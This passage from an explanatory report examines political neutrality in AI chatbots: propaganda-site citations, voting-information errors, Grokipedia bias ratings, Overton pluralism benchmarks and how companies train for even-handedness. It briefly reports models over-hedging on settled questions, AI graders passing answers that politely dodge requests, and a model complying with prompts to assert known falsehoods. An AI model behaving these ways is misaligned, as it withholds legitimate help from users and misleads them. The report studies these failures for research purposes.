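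ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers, and Grok least often, in 7. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks published far more during the period, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left, but a reader would have seen the imbalance whatever its cause. The prompts concerned subjects connected with these sites, so the audit can't show how often chatbots cite them in ordinary election answers. The missing labels are the stronger finding. Even when a chatbot accurately reports what a site published, it could state who funds the site next to its name, as a careful newspaper would.

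Questions about voting procedures should be easier, since election offices publish the answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports on an October 2026 study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found that 13.9% of answers to such questions from seven chatbots and AI search tools were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A rule that sends such questions directly to the official page would probably prevent many of these errors, but there is no equivalent page for questions about the trade war.

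### Thin coverage and planted articles

Chatbots do worse on subjects that few reliable outlets cover. In NewsGuard's test of pro-China claims, they repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that little of Taiwan's local news reaches the international press, and that Chinese state media therefore supply much of the text about Taiwan. The source of some of this text is disguised. For the petition story, Copilot cited AmigoNews, a site that a French government agency had linked to employees of Chinese state media.

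Other operations try to fill the gaps on purpose. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that publishes false stories mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard says one Russian operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, or about 30,000 per claim. Experiments by Schuster and colleagues suggest this could work because repetition alone can outweigh a model's preference for better sources.

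The number of planted articles does not show how many of them end up in chatbots' answers. In NPR's test, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. This may be partly because fact-checkers choose prominent stories, which other journalists also cover. If so, publishing good reporting on neglected subjects may protect chatbots as much as hunting for propaganda does.

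Companies can also block known propaganda sites. Mistral told NewsGuard that its assistant relies on vetted websites and excludes untrustworthy ones, but the assistant had still cited Xinhua for the petition. Blocking all state media would also remove the best evidence of what a government claims. ChatGPT's answer about the petition was better because it included a warning that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Such a warning should come first. When Meta AI repeated the false story about Ukrainian soldiers, the note that it could find no official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph.

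### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Encyclopedias can differ from one another, so a chatbot may not be safer relying on one than on an unknown website. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, written entirely by its model Grok, as a neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of left-wing bias. Other chatbots already cite Grokipedia.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. They had four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rate every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They then compared the ratings with political scientists' assessments of each politician's party.

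The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Both encyclopedias tended to flatter politicians. Grokipedia was particularly favourable to the economic right and less favourable to social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured.

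The comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages. Claude rated only 25% of all the articles as neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral, so a different set of judges could have produced very different totals. The definition of neutrality also came largely from Wikipedia's policy, which could have favored Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues checked this by repeating the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, and 86% of the ratings were identical. This makes the wording an unlikely explanation, but the models may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training, which removing the definition from the prompt would not change.

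According to earlier research, Grokipedia is largely derived from Wikipedia and has poorer citations. If a chatbot finds the same statement in both, it may therefore have only one independent source. When the two disagree about a politician, the chatbot should follow their citations to the voting record or the original report before deciding which account to use.

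## Writing an answer that presents several views

Even with good sources, a model that treats a question, or part of one, as open still has to choose which views to include, how to state them, how much space to give each, what order to put them in, whom to attribute them to, and whether to end with a judgement. Any of these choices can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate.

"Should there be a carbon tax?" is a useful test case. A carbon tax charges for fossil fuels according to how much carbon dioxide they release, which gives people and companies a reason to burn less. Economists can estimate how much a given tax would cut emissions and which households would pay most. Evidence alone can't settle whether the cut is worth the cost or who should pay.

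### Choosing the views and stating them well

A simple list of arguments for and against would hide the disagreements within each side. Some supporters would return the revenue to households in equal payments, and others would spend it on clean energy. Some opponents prefer regulation and subsidies, and others reject any policy that raises energy prices. A few opponents want strict limits on pollution and object that a tax lets rich polluters pay to keep polluting, so they agree with the second group on little besides opposing the tax.

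The list of sides also depends on the country. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* that universal healthcare counts as a left-wing position in the United States, while mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support it. A model that takes its list from US politics will misdescribe the debate elsewhere.

The model should then state each view, with its best reasons, in a way its supporters would recognise. "Opponents worry about the cost" names a concern but gives no argument. A stronger version explains that poor households spend a larger share of their income on fuel, so they would lose a larger share to the tax, and that someone in a village without a bus can't easily drive less. Supporters reply that equal payments could leave many poor households better off. If the model includes that reply, it should also include opponents' replies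 to the arguments for the tax, so that both sides get to respond.

A Google team paid four writers to produce example answers on 89 controversial topics. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that some of the writers contacted friends or relatives with radically different views to understand them better. A chatbot can do something similar by retrieving what a view's supporters have written instead of relying on its opponents' descriptions of it.

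The team's annotators scored answers from 0 to 5, and two answers about lowering the US drinking age to 18 scored well despite their flaws. One, which scored 4, supports the lower age with three specific comparisons, to driving, military service and voting, but supports the current age only with a general remark about protecting young people from alcohol. The other, which scored 4.33, includes an argument missing from the first, that drinking before 21 might interfere with the development of the brain's frontal lobes. But it mentions "a growing number of people" on one side without giving a figure, so readers can't check whether support is growing.

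### Four ways to divide the space

The table applies four rules to a 240-word answer about the carbon tax. The shares of opinion are hypothetical, and each person holds exactly one position. The last four columns show how many words each position gets if a model divides the answer equally between the two sides, in proportion to public support, in proportion to economists' support, or equally among all reasonable views.

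| Position | Public | Economists | Equal sides | By public support | By expert support | Every view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, with revenue returned to households | 30% | 55% | 60 | 72 | 132 | 48 |
| Tax, with revenue spent on clean energy | 15% | 20% | 60 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Regulation and subsidies instead | 15% | 15% | 40 | 36 | 36 | 48 |
| No policy that raises energy prices | 35% | 5% | 40 | 84 | 12 | 48 |
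| Strict limits, because a tax sells a right to pollute | 5% | 5% | 40 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Total for and against a tax | 45% / 55% | 75% / 25% | 120 / 120 | 108 / 132 | 180 / 60 | 96 / 144 |

The same opinions would produce four quite different opening sentences:

- Equal sides: "Supporters say a carbon tax cuts emissions cheaply, while opponents say it raises prices or is the wrong tool."
- Public support: "The most common single view is that the government should not raise energy prices, although more people favour some form of carbon tax."
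- Expert support: "Most economists favour a carbon tax, usually with the revenue returned to households."
- Every view: "People hold at least five positions on a carbon tax, and three of them oppose it for different reasons."

Treating both sides equally is the easiest rule to apply and to defend against complaints. But in this example it would hide that three in four economists support a tax, and it works only if the debate has two sides.

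An answer that gives each view space in proportion to its public support describes public opinion well but is a poor guide to the evidence. A popular misconception would get more space than an unpopular fact, and readers in countries where opinion differs would get different accounts of how the tax works, even though the evidence is the same.

Dividing the words by expert support is closer to Wikipedia's due weight, and it suits claims about what the tax would do. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to adopt it, where it leaves 12 words for the view of a third of the public, enough for "Critics say families would pay more to heat homes and drive cars." Economists know more than most people about how the tax would affect those families, but they have no special authority on how much that hardship should count. Their support for a tax partly reflects their own values, as it did for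 the economists who wanted a higher minimum wage but disagreed about its effect on jobs.

Including every reasonable view ensures that small groups appear. But under this rule, opponents get 144 words only because they hold three positions and supporters hold two. If supporters split over how to pay the rebates, they would gain space without winning over anyone. The rule also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

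A model should treat the question's factual claims and value judgements differently. It should weigh claims about the tax's effects by the evidence and expert support behind them. For the value judgements, it should explain each major position fully enough for its supporters to recognise it. It can then state how much public and expert support each position has. Stating this directly works better than giving popular views more space, because readers don't count words and an unfamiliar view may take longer to explain.

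### Order, attribution and the ending

The view that comes first can look like the default. An answer can instead start with the current law, which is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preference, as the higher-scoring answer about the drinking age does. The model can then order the views by support if it tells the reader it is doing so. If there is no reason for a particular order, the company can vary it between answers so that the same side doesn't always go first.

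Attribution separates what people believe from what the model presents as true, but it can also create false balance. Hoffmann and colleagues warned their writers about this with an example from Wikipedia's policy, in which a sentence attributes the standard account of the Holocaust to Simon Wiesenthal and then says that David Irving disputes it. Naming one person on each side makes a view that almost all historians share appear equal to denial. A named person or organisation can be an example of who holds a view, but doesn't show how many people hold it. "Most economists" and "some economists" are claims about numbers, so they need a source.

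The companies' default is not to take a side on value questions, but this doesn't prevent a model from stating a conclusion about the facts. It can also end by explaining what would make someone prefer one view to another. If surveys confirmed the assumed shares, a short answer might read:

> Most economists favour a carbon tax because it lets people find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. They usually want the revenue returned to households, though some would spend it on clean energy. The public is more divided. Many opponents don't want higher energy prices, which take a bigger share of poorer families' income. Others prefer regulation and subsidies, or object to letting rich polluters pay to keep polluting. A tax with rebates will seem fairer to you if you trust governments to keep returning the money.

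### Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the rule of including every reasonable view as Overton pluralism. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper defines a *correct* answer as one that evidence can prove, or that almost everyone accepts, whatever their background. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them.

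They distinguish this from two other aims. A *steerable* model can answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of an opponent of the tax. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a population does, so with the shares in the table it would support a carbon tax in about 45 of 100 separate answers. That is useful for simulating a survey, but each user would see only one answer, and about 55 of 100 users would see one opposing the tax.

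Because these definitions use the word "or", a belief counts as reasonable if enough people share it, even if the evidence is against it. The behavioural criterion for controversy has the same weakness. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, for example on grounds of safety, but a company would have to supply them. They also acknowledge that a badly defined window could lead to false balance. As one remedy, they suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that the LLMs of the time struggled to do this.

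To find the window, they suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and asking which groups are reasonable, perhaps with a minimum level of support. The choice of minimum matters because the carbon tax answer would include the objection to selling a right to pollute at 5% but not at 10%.

### Measuring how many views an answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this definition into a measurement called the OvertonScore. An answer's *coverage* is the number of viewpoints it represents divided by the number people hold on the question. The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over many questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it.

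The study had 1,208 participants, chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight LLMs represented their perspective, and voted on at least 10 statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted similarly. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4.

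Participants held six viewpoints on the gun control question. The answer from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, covered two of them: that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage was therefore 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

Across all 60 questions, the models' adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 and averaged 0.39. Combining the coverage of all eight models would have raised the adjusted score only to 0.69. The average weighted score was 0.48, lower than the 0.52 that a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score above 0.52.

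The results for climate policy, the topic closest to the carbon tax, show why both versions are useful. Participants held four viewpoints, and no model covered more than one. o4-mini covered the view of about 80% of participants, four models covered only a view that about 5% held, and three covered none. Yet o4-mini and those four models had the same unweighted coverage, 0.25.

These scores should be read with some caution. About 60 people answered each question, and the program could treat one person as a group. It found 19 viewpoints on whether to fire government workers. An answer that misses many tiny groups gets a low unweighted score even if it would satisfy most readers. The ratings measure whether people feel represented, not whether the answer is accurate. All participants lived in the United States, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

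Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings, to avoid a new survey for every model. Its predictions mostly ranked the eight models as participants had, but on the political questions they moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh to first. The researchers recommend using such predictions only to narrow down which models to test in a human study.

Among the seven models that also appeared in an earlier study of political slant, those with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted. With so few models, this pattern could easily be due to chance. But seeming neutral is different from representing many views, since a vague centrist answer may offend nobody and still leave out what most people think.

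### Google's task with supplied arguments

An answer can also lose views between the sources and the final text. Google researchers Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied this step in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, using the NPOV Response Task, named after Wikipedia's neutral point of view. They took arguments from ProCon, a Britannica website that lists pros and cons on 72 topics. For each question, they gave an LLM one to three arguments for each side, in equal numbers. The model had to write an introductory sentence and then express all the supplied arguments and no others.

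They counted an answer as containing a *hallucination* if it included at least one argument that the model had not been given, and a *coverage error* if it completely omitted one that the model had been given. A hallucinated argument may be true and even important, because the definition concerns whether the model followed its material. The developers who choose that material therefore control the content.

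When the researchers set the model to vary its wording more, 20% of its answers contained errors. They tried three ways to detect these errors. The first compared the words in the answer with those in the arguments, the second measured how strongly each supplied word had influenced the answer, and the third used an LLM they had trained on examples of good and faulty answers.

To make faulty examples with little effort, the researchers left a good answer unchanged and edited the list of arguments. If they removed an argument from the list, the answer contained an "invented" one, and if they added an argument, the answer omitted it.

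The LLM detector scored 95.3% for invented arguments and 90.5% for omitted ones. Each score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best of the other methods scored 84.0% and 85.2%.

The detector did worse on less clear-cut errors, scoring 85.1% on additions and 75.6% on omissions. These errors included arguments that the model had partly dropped, slightly changed or assigned to the wrong side. Assigning an argument to the wrong side is a serious error, because a reader would think that opponents of a carbon tax argue for it.

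The task left the hardest choices to ProCon's editors, and its format allowed only two sides. Chang and colleagues also did not resolve when an answer should say "many experts" and when it should say "a few experts".

### Later work

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model to write the whole answer without supplied arguments. With the best training method, 99% of answers passed as neutral, compared with 97% for the strongest simpler method. The share that oversimplified the issue fell much more, from about 31% to 9%, and the share with supporting details rose from 60% to 85%. Passing a neutrality check is therefore a low standard, since an answer can pass and still oversimplify the issue or lack supporting details.

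An LLM did this grading, so the percentages partly reflect that model's preferences. The LLM can also overlook weaknesses, such as those in the best method's sample answer about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party). According to that answer, "some people" consider the practice "a legitimate way to ensure that all voices are heard". The answer doesn't identify these people or explain how gerrymandering would achieve that.

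The team also departed from Wikipedia by not ranking scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. This suits values, such as the belief that polluters have a duty to pay, but not claims that studies can test, such as the claim that the tax would not reduce emissions. The team excluded topics with a scientific consensus, but a topic without one can still include claims that evidence has settled.

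Other researchers have tried to make models cover more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that ordinary training to make models helpful already shifts them towards longer answers that combine the content of several shorter ones. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a reference list of perspectives. Each perspective in an answer could match only one on the list, so a general sentence could not count several times. They also rewarded distinctness. One model's average score for expressing the listed perspectives was 27.2 out of 100 when they simply asked it for several views, and 46.7 after this training.

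However, a machine generated those perspectives before people reviewed them, and the researchers had an LLM add more where a topic had fewer than five. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a diverse answer can still include views that the relevant population doesn't hold. They want evidence that the views are valid as well as a count of how many appear. Of the 29 works on pluralism that met their criteria for comparison by October 2026, only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none measured it for a particular country or social group.

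Models also have difficulty counting views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested them on material from Reddit and the debate website Kialo, and found that they tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. They also misread concessions. A person who writes "a carbon tax would cut emissions, but I oppose it" concedes one point without supporting the tax.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that LLMs cover fewer of the views in real discussions when the user reveals a belief. A company should therefore test its chatbot with both "Should we have a carbon tax?" and "I think a carbon tax is a scam. Should we have one?"

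### Is full neutrality impossible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality, including presenting several views. The table applies these techniques to the carbon tax.

| Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as what a carbon tax is | Can frustrate users, and the choice of fact can favour a side |
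| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Can be long, and may create false balance |
| Output transparency | An answer with any bias labelled | The answer may persuade people despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | The same treatment whoever asks | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | Can reinforce the user's biases |
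| System transparency | A published description of the chatbot's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different slants | Users need to know each one's slant |

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what the companies' policies require, because it is the only one of these techniques that gives a single user the competing arguments in one answer. Reflective neutrality is barely neutral, since a model using it would give two people opposite answers about the same tax. Disclosing a bias is honest, but the user still has to correct for the bias.

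Fisher and colleagues tested which techniques LLMs used. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of these. The models are old, and an LLM labelled the answers, with human checkers agreeing only 75% of the time. A direct answer also isn't right for every article in the declaration, such as the right to "favourable remuneration". Still, the result shows that a model can learn to present several views so thoroughly that it does so even when it should answer directly.

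They give several reasons why full neutrality is impossible. The idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance. The political centre is also a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or foresee all the consequences of an answer. Models also learn from biased data, and their answers vary by chance.

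Some of these arguments against neutrality prove less than they seem to. The centre is a position on the carbon tax, but describing five positions fairly doesn't mean taking another one. The point about taking no position is a good objection to refusals, but an answer that explains the weaker side's case lets readers consider it. Uncertainty about intentions makes neutrality hard to verify, but it could still exist. Chance variation doesn't rule it out either, since even a fair coin sometimes lands on heads.

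The argument about tolerance is stronger. An answer that explains both sides treats both as worth hearing, so someone who thinks their opponents don't deserve a hearing will not find it neutral. Perceptions of bias also differ in less extreme cases. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2018 survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC was biased to the right, and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it was biased to the left.

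*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) makes the claim more precise by citing the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible. An accurate explanation of rebates, for example, may win supporters for a carbon tax however it is worded. But a company can still apply the same rules to each side and try not to favour either. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. Their title is therefore right that a company can't be neutral in every sense at once, but a company doesn't need to promise that. It should specify which kind of neutrality it promises, so that others can check. Stray's maximum equal approval is one such standard.

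### How these answers fail

In August 2023 a journalist asked two Google systems whether slavery was beneficial. They were Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, and SGE, a trial version of AI summaries in search. According to the Tom's Hardware opinion piece *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils*, SGE listed ways slavery had helped the US economy. Its list of downsides included that slave labour was inefficient and held back the southern economy. Bard replied that there was "no easy answer" and gave pros and cons.

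These answers treated a basic moral question as open, and they also failed to present multiple perspectives. SGE's pros and cons both concerned the economy, so its apparently balanced list left out the perspective of enslaved people. The answers could have addressed the economic question by explaining who profited and at whose expense. Microsoft's Bing Chat came close, replying that slavery benefited nobody except the slave owners, who exploited millions of people.

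Missing attribution made other answers worse. One SGE answer included the claim that fascism improves "peace and order", and the journalist traced the answer's arguments for fascism to a lesson website for Nigerian students. When another user asked whether she would go to heaven, SGE presented a Christian doctrine of salvation as fact. Adding "many Christians believe" would have fixed that answer, but attribution would not have fixed the one about fascism, because naming a weak source doesn't make its claim worth including.

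The journalist, Avram Piltch, concluded that chatbots should stay silent on questions about how to feel or what to do. Silence would have prevented the bad answers but also Bing Chat's good one. The piece is based on his tests and some by a search specialist, so it can't show how often such answers appeared.

Newer failures are often less obvious. An answer may call the carbon tax "a complex issue with strong opinions on both sides", which is equally true of abortion or zoning and doesn't explain what either side thinks. It may give evidence for supporters but only a feeling for opponents, as in "supporters cite evidence that emissions would fall, while opponents fear higher bills". Or it may group all opponents of the tax together, so that people who want stricter limits on pollution seem to share the reasons of people who want none. The opposite error is to present two wordings of one view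 as separate positions, which makes an answer look more diverse than it is.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should write down the main positions on the question before reading the answer, and then check the following:

1. Is each part that the answer treats as open really open? Settled facts should not appear as one side's opinion.
2. Which positions from the reviewer's list are missing, and does the answer include any that nobody seems to hold?
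3. Has the answer merged people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or split one view into several?
4. Would a supporter of each view accept the summary of it? If possible, the reviewer should ask one.
5. Do all the major views get specific reasons, and do replies appear on more than one side?
6. Does the answer distinguish public support from expert support, and does it have a source for each?
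7. Is every opinion attributed to the people who hold it, and every argument to the correct side?
8. Would any sentence fit an answer on a completely different topic? If so, the model should delete it or make it specific.
9. Does the ending follow from the evidence, or make clear which value it depends on?
10. Do the views and their strength stay the same when a supporter and an opponent each ask the question several times?

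## Training and instructing a model to follow the policy

To make a model follow a policy, a company has to turn the policy into training data or give it to the model as an instruction. A reviewer can mark an answer about a carbon tax as one-sided, but correcting that answer doesn't change what the next user gets.

### From written rules to behaviour

Developers usually start by training the model on example answers that follow the policy. Good examples teach the model to state the facts, attribute the opinions, and leave the verdict to the user, but they are less effective at teaching it when to use this format. If nearly all the examples about politics present several views, the model may hedge on settled political questions too.

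Ratings, from people or another model, can cover more situations, because judging an answer takes less time than writing one. In the usual version of the reward model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that leans towards a carbon tax to one that leans against it, the first answer's score will be about 0.41 higher.

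When developers use reinforcement learning to raise the LLM's scores, they normally include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because an unrestrained model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, training that reaches the optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model first gave the two carbon tax answers equally often. With a *β* of 1, it would give the favourable answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters, but with a *β* of 0.1 it would do so 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become an almost uniform slant, even though none of the individual ratings looks extreme.

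Using models as raters is cheaper, but they make mistakes of their own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two AI graders that checked whether pairs of answers treated opposing political requests equally. One grader, GPT-5, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a company used such ratings in training, its model could learn to dodge requests politely.

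The quickest tool is the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Changes to it take effect without new training, so it is useful for fixing problems. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, it largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, says that prompts have to keep up as models and products change.

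| Method | Suited to fixing | Poorly suited to fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Format, tone and attribution | Questions unlike the examples |
| Ratings and a reward model | Faults that raters can see when they compare answers | Errors that raters miss and slants that they share |
| Reinforcement learning | Habits that affect many topics | A faulty reward, which it amplifies |
| System prompt | Sudden problems and rules for one product | Gaps in knowledge or skill; behaviour in products that don't use the prompt |

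None of these methods reliably supplies facts about events after training, but training and instructions can teach a model when to look them up. In April 2026, Anthropic tested this with more than 600 prompts about the US midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of the prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%.

### Anthropic's even-handedness training

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it trains for political neutrality. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to a list of first-person traits. The traits include answering so that people can "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" and, on subjects such as abortion and gun control, the statement "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Another trait is respect for traditional values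 and institutions alongside more progressive views.

These traits mostly describe how Claude should present itself, and they give it little help in telling settled questions from open ones. One trait could make that harder by defining Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". That restraint is reasonable when a user opposes a carbon tax, but it would discourage Claude from correcting a user who believes that vaccines cause autism, as a consensus answer requires. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but it doesn't explain which aim should take priority when the two conflict. It calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

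Anthropic now relies heavily on its constitution to train Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude writes synthetic training data based on it. This produces examples on far more topics than human writers could cover. But because the data reflects Claude's interpretation of the constitution, a misreading could carry over to later versions. The public can also help choose a model's principles. Anthropic (2023) drew up a set of 75 with input from about 1,000 Americans.

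Anthropic uses few fixed rules partly because training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions may learn to put protecting itself above helping the user. A rule to give both sides of every political question might similarly teach the model to avoid committing to anything.

The system prompt repeats the policy at the start of every Claude.ai conversation. Anthropic found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method". Anthropic changed the even-handedness instructions for Claude Opus 5 twice around the 2026 midterms. The July version already included instructions to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, and to end with opposing views or disputes over the evidence.

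On October 30, four days before the election, Anthropic added rules about candidates. Claude should give every side the same effort and tone, and its answers should differ only where the facts differ. If a user only asks where a candidate stands, Claude should not volunteer arguments from critics or supporters. The user's party is "context, not the answer", so Claude should not direct a Democrat to the Democratic candidate just because of their party.

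On November 9, after the election, Anthropic made the instructions on voting advice more detailed. Claude can now name a candidate who fits the views a user has described, but it should not name a party, fill out a ballot or infer a vote from party membership alone. This distinction is sensible but can make little difference in practice. A user's support for lower taxes and stricter abortion laws strongly suggests a party, so advice based on those views will often match advice based on party membership.

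Such requests are rare in ordinary weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% concerned elections or voting on Election Day. Users were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and may find few good sources, so a slanted answer could matter more there than in a Senate race.

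The policy also doesn't cover every use of Claude. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's API can configure it to reflect their own views. Anthropic publishes past and current prompts for its consumer apps, but Willison (2026) notes that it doesn't do so for Claude Code or Cowork. When Anthropic compared Claude's slant with that of other companies' models in 2025, it included the system prompt, so Claude's scores don't show the effect of training alone.

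A model that follows instructions well may also follow bad ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts instructing it to assert claims it knew were false. Even if a company trains a model to give consensus answers, a customer's instructions can override that training.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

Training for accuracy can shift a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data such as common misconceptions and science questions. They then had the models score more than 13,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in each pair on the same topic.

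The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

Some of this may reflect the facts. A right-leaning statement about climate change may contradict established science, and a reward model trained on truth should then mark it down. But facts alone can't determine whether the government should subsidise health care. The training data could also have contained political opinions presented as facts, though the team looked for openly political content and found little.

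Another explanation is that the lean comes from pre-training. A reward model starts out as a pre-trained LLM. If careful, factual prose often appears alongside left-leaning opinions in the pre-training text, training the model to reward such prose may also make it reward those opinions. Larger models may learn more of these associations, which would fit the results. The lean could also come from the test itself, because an LLM wrote the pairs of statements and may have worded the left-leaning ones more carefully.

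The right remedy depends on the cause of the apparent political slant. If it comes from pre-training, removing political sentences from the truthfulness data will do little, and the company may need to train the reward model to score comparable statements from each side equally. If it comes from a flaw in the test, that training could create a real slant.

Later evidence is only indirect. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the default positions of four OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs on contested policies were more often liberal than conservative. This fits the earlier result but doesn't replicate it, because finished chatbots have been through several kinds of training. A proper replication would start from several base models and use statements written by people on each side.

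### When a model judges what is good for the user

*From Delegates to Trustees* applies a distinction that political theorists have long discussed to language models. A *delegate* votes as constituents want, while a *trustee* votes for what seems best for them. A chatbot that flatters its users behaves like a poor delegate. The study tested what happens when a model tries to serve users' long-term interests instead, as a trustee would.

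Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and then had each LLM vote for them. As a delegate, the LLM predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed. In the simpler of two versions, it made separate estimates for the short and long term and combined them:

Total = *α* × short-term estimate + (1 − *α*) × long-term estimate

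The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. For example, suppose a limit on carbon emissions scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and having no limit scores 60 and 50. If *α* is 0.9, the totals are 44 and 59, so the trustee votes against the limit. If *α* is 0.2, the totals are 72 and 52, so it votes for the limit.

When the models acted as delegates, they voted to restrict carbon emissions, a policy with broad expert support, on behalf of 75% of the voters on average. This rose to nearly 100% when they acted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term. But the same thing happened with contested policies. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, close to the models' own default position. On raising the minimum wage, three of the models followed their default for about two-thirds of the voters as delegates and for at least 95% as trustees, while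 for Claude Sonnet the share fell from 36% to 28%.

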